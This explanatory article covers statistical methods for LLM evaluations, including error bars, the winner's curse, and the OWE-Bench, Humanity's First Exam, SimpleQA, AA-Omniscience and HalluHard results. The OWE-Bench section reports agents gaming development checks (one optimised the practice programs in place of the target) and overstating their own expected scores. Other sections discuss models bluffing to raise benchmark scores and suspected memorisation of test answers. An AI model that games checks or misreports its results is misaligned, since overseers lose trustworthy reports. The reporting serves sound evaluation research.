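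The clustered standard error can be much larger than the ordinary one. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed Anthropic models' results on it, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On the arithmetic test, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

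Clustering could also change the result for prompts A and B. Suppose the team wrote five questions about each of 100 documents, and the differences between A and B within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. The interval for B's gain widens to about −0.3 to 6.3 points, so the result is no longer significant. Adding more questions about the same documents would help less than adding documents. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this idea to planning new tests from earlier results.

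Small test sets cause a different problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using it on specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred, where they find that it usually produces error bars that are far too narrow. For example, if a system gets 30 out of 30 right, the theorem's formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the system were known never to fail. A Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies that could plausibly have produced the observed score, runs from 89% to 100%. A simple Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand gives nearly the same lower limit.

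Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods and alternatives like these, which take at most a few lines of code. The choice of method barely matters for A and B, since the paired calculation and McNemar's test both give a significant result, but it matters much more for a team with 40 questions.

Even a correct method can detect only large differences in a very small sample. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, compares conditions on 45 scenarios using an exact version of McNemar's test. Five changes all in the same direction are not quite significant, but six are, so the smallest significant difference is 6 out of 45, or about 13 percentage points. *SudoBench* also flags differences that are significant but smaller than the test could reliably detect. This warning is useful because when a weak test does find a small effect, the estimate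 is often exaggerated by chance.

The earlier distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population comes from AI 800-3, the statistical guidance NIST published in February 2026. The error bars also depend on which accuracy is being measured. If the 500 questions are the only ones that matter, such as a list of approved customer queries, there is no sampling error from choosing them, only variation between runs, so the ordinary formula gives an interval that is too wide. NIST found pairs of models that appeared to differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

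NIST also shows how to analyse results with a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. On results from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how abilities and difficulties behave, which evaluators can partly check. The difficulty estimates also help evaluators find errors, because a question that strong models unexpectedly fail may have a wrong answer key. A team comparing two prompts on a few hundred questions doesn't need this method, but it is worth the effort for a large comparison of many models.

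### When the winner is the best of twenty

The interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points assumes that the team compared only A and B. If B was the best of 20 prompts, part of its lead is probably luck, and the team can estimate how much.

Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good, and any two of them disagree on 41 of the 500 questions. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.28 points. Each prompt contributes half of that variance, so chance variation in a single prompt's score has a standard deviation of 1.28/√2, or 0.91 points. On average, the highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the centre. The top-scoring prompt will therefore look about 1.7 points better than it is (0.91 × 1.87). The overestimate is 1.1 points with five prompts and 2.3 with 100.

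Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can arise even when the model has learned nothing from the test questions.

Usually some of the prompts really are better, so bias accounts for less of the winner's lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²) × s × k when the selection questions are fresh. Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, s is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and k is the expected maximum, 1.87 for 20 prompts. If half the variation is real, the best of the 20 prompts will look about 2.4 points better than average, and half of that lead will be real. The team should still choose it but expect its score to fall on new questions.

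Repeated tuning makes this worse when the team keeps every change that raises the score. If a change lowers the true score by 1.3 points and the test has a standard error of 1.3 points, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured effect will be about 2 points too high on average, so the team will adopt a harmful change that looks like a small gain. An automatic system that tries hundreds of changes will accept many like it.

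The simplest remedy is to measure the winner once on held-out questions. If data is scarce, a team can instead choose the best prompt on one half of the questions, score it on the other half, swap the halves, and repeat with many random splits. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether an automatic prompt optimiser had discarded good prompts. The optimiser produced 152 candidates in 12 runs on a multilingual toxicity-detection test. The best candidate in each run appeared to beat the optimiser's final choice by 2.1 points on average. With separate data for choosing and scoring, that advantage disappeared. The difference was −0.1 points, and the interval ruled out a loss of more than 1.1 points from keeping the optimiser's choice.

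*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a related method, SIREN, that scores the selected prompts on repeated held-out splits. Its estimates were 0.03 to 0.09 points too low on average, a far smaller error than that of a method designed only to score many prompts efficiently. The team may choose different prompts on different splits, so the result measures how well its way of choosing works. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record what they changed in each round of tuning, why, and how it affected the result. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether B was the second prompt the team tried or the fiftieth.

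### OWE-Bench: how well do development scores hold up?

AI agents now do much of this kind of tuning themselves, testing a version of their work, changing it and testing again. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well their scores hold up on cases they haven't seen. The benchmark, published in November by the company Mercor, has 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Agents have 4 to 18 hours per task. They can use a set of provided cases while they work, but hidden cases determine the final score. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result.

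Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both sets of cases the same way, the three strongest models averaged 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones. Across all fourteen, the average gap was 18 points.

Not all of the gap can be attributed to over-tuning, because Cole and colleagues deliberately made some hidden cases different, for instance by asking for a fault detector that works on unfamiliar machines. On the nine tasks where the provided and hidden cases came from the same source, the average gap was 10.6 points, and on five of them it was at most 3.1. Even on these nine tasks, the hidden cases may be harder. The researchers checked this on a task about designing concrete buildings by scoring the best-known designs on both sets. Scores for the agents' designs fell more than scores for the best-known designs, but about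 half of the extra drop was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

The development scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Submitting the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points compared with a random attempt, about half the gain from always picking the attempt with the best hidden score. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both scores, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a gap of 35 points between the two scores and ranked eighth on the hidden score but would have ranked fifth on the provided cases. A development score can therefore help identify the better version even when it is a poor estimate of how good that version is.

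The agents were badly overconfident. When the researchers gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to forecast the hidden score, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average. The models forecast a gap of only 5.5 points between the two sets, and their 80% intervals contained the hidden score in just 55% of runs.

Telling agents to check more carefully didn't help. In a follow-up experiment on two tasks, new runs had one more hour to revise finished work. Runs told to validate every change left the work untouched more often (18% of the time against 3%) but scored no better, probably because they were checking against the same limited cases. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them. Among the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every development check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads.

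Mercor accepted only tasks that strong agents found difficult, so gaps on routine work may be smaller. Still, a team that lets an agent tune its prompts should keep the held-out questions where the agent can't reach them and not accept the agent's estimate of how well the result will generalise.

### When the same question gets different answers

So far, the team has run each prompt once on each question. If it ran A again, some answers would change even though the prompt was the same. Suppose rerunning either prompt changes the result on 20 questions. That is about half as many disagreements as switching prompts produced.

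Averaging several runs per question reduces this noise. With five runs of each prompt, the variance of the difference falls from 0.081 to 0.049. If the average gain is still 3 points, its interval narrows to 1.1 to 4.9. The number of questions needed to detect such a gain falls from about 700 to 430, but each prompt now has to produce 2,150 answers. Repeated runs make sense when experts have to write and label every question. When questions are easy to produce, the team should add more of them instead.

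Miller averages the runs for each question before calculating the standard error, because five runs on 500 questions are not 2,500 independent results. Repeating the test can't remove the luck of which questions are in it. In his example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For questions with one-word answers, he suggests scoring the model by the probability it assigns to the right word, which removes the randomness between runs without reruns.

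Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers nearly repeatable, unless the product will use that setting. At zero, the model may always get a true/false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. In his example, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which reruns can't reduce.

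Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer the same question. Suppose both average 98%. The first has a 98% chance of being right on every question, so it answers a given question correctly ten times in a row 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The second is always right on 96% of the questions and has an even chance on each of the others, so it answers a randomly chosen question correctly ten times in a row 96% of the time. This difference matters when, for example, a company runs the same job every night. A customer who asks ten different, randomly chosen questions has an 82% chance of ten right answers from either system.

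NIST found a real example in two reasoning tasks on which the models it tested averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and the questions differed more in difficulty. When the models judged whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more. Majority voting over several runs could help when a model is right more often than not on a question, but it can't fix an error that the model makes every time.

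### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark, which Google published in November, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of a task that differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

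From the six answers, they estimated the chance that four attempts would all be right. If a model gets five of the six right, its ordinary accuracy on that question is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so its score for four correct attempts is 33%. For the strictest score, the researchers multiplied these results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 attempts are right.

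The table shows the top five models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column is the one-try score raised to the 16th power, which is the expected result if errors fell at random.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | 16 tries if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
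| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. A drop was inevitable, since one mistake in 16 fails the whole family, but it was much smaller than random errors would have caused because the mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, almost always solved a question on every attempt or on none. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

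A model that failed one question in a family of four usually solved the other three, so a single version of each task would have missed many of the failures. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models made few errors on the other three. A team can do the same in its own tests with little effort by writing a few variants of its most important questions. It should then treat each family as a cluster when it calculates error bars, as Kelly and colleagues did.

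The 86% is not an estimate of how often these models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody measured whether they would be right 16 times in a row. The score also counts refusals, cut-off answers and software faults as errors. If these had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's score would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%.

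Misreading images caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent it. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on visual tasks. A team that wants to save money with a lower setting therefore needs to test consistency separately on each kind of input its product receives.

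## SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience: hallucination on short factual questions

*Humanity's First Exam* counts a refusal as an error, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Guessing does little harm when the task is to count coffee mugs, but a wrong answer to a factual question, such as which year a court decided a case, can mislead someone who would otherwise have looked it up. Tests of short factual answers therefore record abstentions separately from wrong answers. Combining the two into one score is harder, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first.

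Most of these tests give the model no search tool, though many products have one. Memory matters even when a model can search, because the model has to know what to search for. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a user asks about MCP, meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

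### Writing questions with only one answer

OpenAI published SimpleQA, the best-known early test of this kind, in October 2024. Jason Wei and colleagues collected 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. These conditions exclude "What is Kafka's best novel?", because readers can disagree about the answer, and "Who is the prime minister of Japan?", because the answer changes.

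One person wrote each question and its answer. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the answer key 94.4% of the time. The researchers read the mismatches, blamed about half of them on the grader or the third person, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

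An LLM judge graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined 35%. Scores were low partly because OpenAI had selected questions that were difficult for the older GPT-4.

Google later reduced the set to 1,000 questions and called it SimpleQA Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google balanced the topics, corrected the answer key and removed highly similar questions, which add little information. Errors in the key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows everything scores 97%, and a two-point gap between strong models may only mean that one of them gives more of the same wrong answers as the key.

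AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, covers professional knowledge instead of general trivia. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard, and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

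Automation makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions. People review the results, but this is probably a weaker check than SimpleQA's, in which two people had to reach the same answer independently. If the program extracts the wrong answer from a source, a reviewer who sees that answer next to the question may accept it, leaving the error in the answer key.

AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the response counts as not attempted.

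### Three measures that can disagree

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for anything else. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score.

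Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the same 100 questions, and neither gives a partially correct answer.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 36 | 11 |
| Declined | 4 | 44 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 36/40 = 90% | 11/55 = 20% |
| Index | 60 − 36 = 24 | 45 − 11 = 34 |

X answers more questions correctly, so it does better on accuracy, but Y does better on the other two measures because it usually declines to answer when it would have been wrong.

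The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. X's 90% means that when X fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one nine times in ten. X is wrong on 36% of all questions and on 37.5% of the questions it attempts. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mistakenly described the rate as the share of wrong answers among all answers, while reporting a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the model's correct and wrong answers would total 142%. The model was wrong on 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

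Real models have often split in the same way as X and Y. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of questions and its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36%, but led the index with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with 13 points despite a hallucination rate of 88%, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. It led because it answered far more questions correctly than its rivals.

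The index and the hallucination rate can also both rise from one version of a model to the next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain. Its additional right answers outnumbered any additional wrong ones by 7 per 100 questions. This is an improvement only for users who can tolerate the wrong answers.

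### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' tests encourage models to bluff. Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce plausible text. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about someone can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after this stage a model will invent answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

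Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but developers have little incentive to do this if the best-known tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for such answers.

Suppose a model thinks an answer has a probability q of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing pays however small q is. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average. This is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). Kalai and colleagues therefore propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and setting the penalty at:

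k = t/(1 − t)

A model then gains by answering only if its confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the 90% threshold, a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1), so it should decline.

AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%. X attempts 40 more questions than Y, which gives it 15 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. X therefore scores higher than Y only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 15/25, or 0.6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 37.5%. With a penalty of 3, Y would score 12 and X would score −48.

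SimpleQA's summary score also encourages some guessing. It is the harmonic mean, or F1 score, of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For N questions, A attempts and c correct answers, this simplifies to 2c/(N + A). Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator, so a guess raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1 score. GPT-4o's F1 score was about 38%, so it could gain on average from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. The F1 score puts X ahead of Y (61% to 58%), and it put GPT-4o ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38% to 35%). AA-Omniscience's index would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o (−7 to −23).

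OpenAI gave an example from its own models when it published the paper. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined 52% of the questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the older model first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

### Too much abstention, and who sets the penalty

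A penalty for wrong answers can favor a model that rarely answers, even though such a model is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on their index, placing fourth out of 36 models. They argue that such extreme caution is rare in practice, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. The objection is also weaker now that scores have risen and zero is far behind the leaders. The index also discourages excessive caution, because a model that withholds an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average (0.8 − 0.2).

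The hallucination rate on its own, however, can make a model look good just for declining to answer. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Combining the rate with accuracy only partly solves this. The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that always declined would earn 5 of those 15 points, X would earn 6.5 and Y would earn 8.5.

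The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. A wrong date for a film does little harm, while a wrong drug dose can kill, so no single penalty suits every user. Kalai and colleagues accept this but think the test should state its threshold anyway. A model that is given the threshold can adjust its caution to match, so the same model could come first at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, the ranking depends partly on which model happens to use the level of caution that scores best. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how confident they need to be. A model that answers only when it is 90% certain will score lower than one that answers at 60%, even if they know the same facts.

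A team that has the raw counts can apply its own penalty. If a wrong answer about refunds costs the electronics shop five times as much as a right one saves, the shop should use a penalty of 5, and its assistant should answer only when it is at least 83% confident. This threshold works only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. An assistant that is right only half the time when it is "90% sure" will still give too many wrong answers, and the penalty will lower its score.

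Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the opposite approach to measure knowledge alone. When given SimpleQA Verified questions without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Each model's accuracy therefore depended on how often it guessed as well as on its knowledge. Epoch AI tested nine extra instructions on 12 models. In August 2026 it adopted one that calls the test "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong, and retired its earlier scores. The average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

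This makes Epoch AI's figures a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but the figures no longer show whether models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. It also shows how much the prompt affects how often a model declines. A developer whose assistant declines too often can try a different instruction before looking for a different model.

Models can also hallucinate less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had only become more cautious in general, it would also have declined questions it could have answered correctly, and its accuracy would have fallen.

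### Scores on the October 2026 version

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1 in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first at its launch on October 28, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has since overtaken it. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, the best on both measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two of its lower settings come next on both, with net scores of 65 and 64. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, also at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, at 8%. No GPT model is in the top three on any measure. On the old version, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

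Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model was wrong on about 12% of questions. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Carbon at medium reasoning was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would be in the top three.

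A user who can check the answers would probably prefer Fable 5.2, which answers more questions correctly. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while Carbon would score above zero if its accuracy were above about 27%. This assumes both models give the same answers as before. If the prompt stated the penalty, Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often and score much higher.

The score differences between Fable 5.2's settings are too small to conclude much from. With 3,000 questions answered once each, the 95% interval around a net score of 67 is about ±2.4 points, even if the questions are independent. A paired comparison might still detect a difference between the settings.

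These percentages also don't estimate how often the models are wrong in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, and the models can't look anything up. The best model may depend on the subject. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science.

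### Why the two versions are not comparable

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version, along with saturated questions, which had become too easy to show differences between models. It also added new questions, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and changed the grader from a Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Because of these changes, most models score lower on the new version.

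Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and index without changing its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 4,000 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,000 wrong and declines 1,000. Its accuracy is 67%, its index is 50 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the testers then remove 2,000 questions that it answered correctly, its accuracy falls to 50% and its index to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from the questions the model got wrong or declined. The new questions and the new grader could still raise or lower that rate.

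Fable 5.2's net score was 67 on the new version of the test, and Fable 5.1's was 43 on the old one. Fable 5.2 is probably better, since the change of questions lowered most models' scores, but the 24-point difference isn't a reliable measure of the improvement. Measuring that would require running both models on the same version.

Artificial Analysis again published some of the questions and kept the rest private. For 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the correlation between the net scores on the two sets was 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. If every model had gained ten points on the public questions by memorising them, the correlation would still be almost perfect, but the average difference would have shown the gain. A developer can therefore use the public questions to estimate roughly a model's score on the private ones.

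The match is weaker evidence that models don't memorise published questions. Artificial Analysis had removed the questions it published in 2025, so models had little opportunity to train on the new public set. An average over 86 models could also hide one that had seen the answers. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the answers to SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are all public. The launch figures are most useful as a baseline. If later models score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is a likely cause. The figures can't reveal errors common to both sets, such as a misreading by the agent that wrote the questions.

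## HalluHard and the summarisation tests: hallucination in long answers and answers from sources

Evaluators usually grade long answers one claim at a time. A grader can mark the answer to a short factual question right or wrong, but a page of advice on a medical guideline may make twenty statements, most of them right, and a single mark would not show how many are wrong or which ones.

### Splitting an answer into claims

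The grader, usually an LLM, first splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact that can be checked separately. "The drug, approved in 2011, blocks two enzymes" contains two claims, one about the approval date and one about the enzymes. Each claim has to make sense out of context, so the grader replaces "the drug" with its name. It then looks for evidence, either in a supplied document or on the web, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. If the evidence gives the approval date as 2013, the grader marks the date as contradicted. If it finds nothing either way, it marks the date as unsupported, though the date may still be true.

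An "unsupported" verdict therefore depends on how well the grader searched. FActScore (2023) helped establish the practice of scoring a long text by the share of its atomic facts that a source supports. SAFE, released with the LongFact benchmark in 2024, added web search. It runs five searches for each claim, then decides whether the results support it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the proof is in a table halfway down a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

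The best models now do very well on LongFact, whose topics are well documented online. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% of claims for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, even without web search. That is less reassuring for someone who reads whole answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-claim answer contains at least one error is:

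1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

In practice, errors within an answer tend to cluster, as they do across related test questions. A hundred such answers contain 2,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The errors could all be in one answer or each be in a different one, so between 1% and 20% of the answers contain an error. A team that cares about whole answers should count the answers that contain errors directly.

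### HalluHard: checking whether the cited source supports the claim

HalluHard is a harder test, from researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and several German institutes. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, because models hallucinate more about subjects that rarely appear in their training data. After the model answers an opening question, another LLM plays the user and asks two follow-ups, one at a time, based on the conversation so far. Each conversation therefore has three answers.

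The model must support its factual claims with in-text citations, which give the grader specific sources to check. For the legal, research and medical questions, an LLM extracts the claims that have citations. The grader searches for each cited source, reads web pages and PDFs in full, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It can search up to five times and stops when it has enough evidence. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

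In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge" and correctly cited the SimpleQA paper. The topics are diverse, but SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, so the claim is wrong. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss the error.

In the legal domain, the grader must fail a reference with a wrong year or page number and count a partly supported claim as unsupported. A true claim attached to the wrong source also fails. The rate is therefore best read as the share of cited claims that a reader couldn't confirm from the citation, which is higher than the share that are false. It also misses some errors, because the extractor ignores claims without a citation and a claim doesn't count as a hallucination if the grader can't open the source.

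Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader reads each one as a whole and looks for invented packages, imports and functions. For example, "pandas.read_jsonl" sounds plausible but doesn't exist in pandas, a popular data-analysis library. An answer with even one such invention counts as hallucinated.

### When web search helps

Fan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, each with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both. To save money, they used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited domains and checked five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per domain. They used all 200 programming questions, which gave 600 answers. The table shows the hallucination rates.

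| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (whole answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where the models were worst at citing from memory. It also halved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in programming and lowered Opus 4.5's rate in law by 12 points. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, but both increases could easily be chance. Even if every claim were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's change in law would run from about −1.3 to 5.5 points, and the interval for Opus 4.5's change in programming would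 be wider.

Search also reversed the ranking of the two models in all four domains. Without search, GPT-5.2 had the lower hallucination rate in law, research and medicine, and Opus 4.5 had the lower rate in programming. With search, Opus 4.5 had the lower rate in the first three, though the gap in law was small, and GPT-5.2 had the lower rate in programming. A team that tested the models without search and then released one with search could have chosen the model that hallucinated more.

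HalluHard's average needs careful interpretation because it combines rates per claim with rates per answer. Opus 4.5 with search had a failure rate of about 29% in both medicine and programming, but the medical figure is a share of claims and the programming figure is a share of answers. If 29% of claims fail independently, 82% of answers with five claims contain at least one failure. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* also gives a rate of about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, although GPT-5.2's average was 38.2%.

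Search is much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, the source didn't support 30% of Opus 4.5's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's. In about three-quarters of Opus 4.5's remaining failures and nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's, the model cited a real source correctly but misreported its contents. These errors are harder for a user to catch because the link works and the title looks right.

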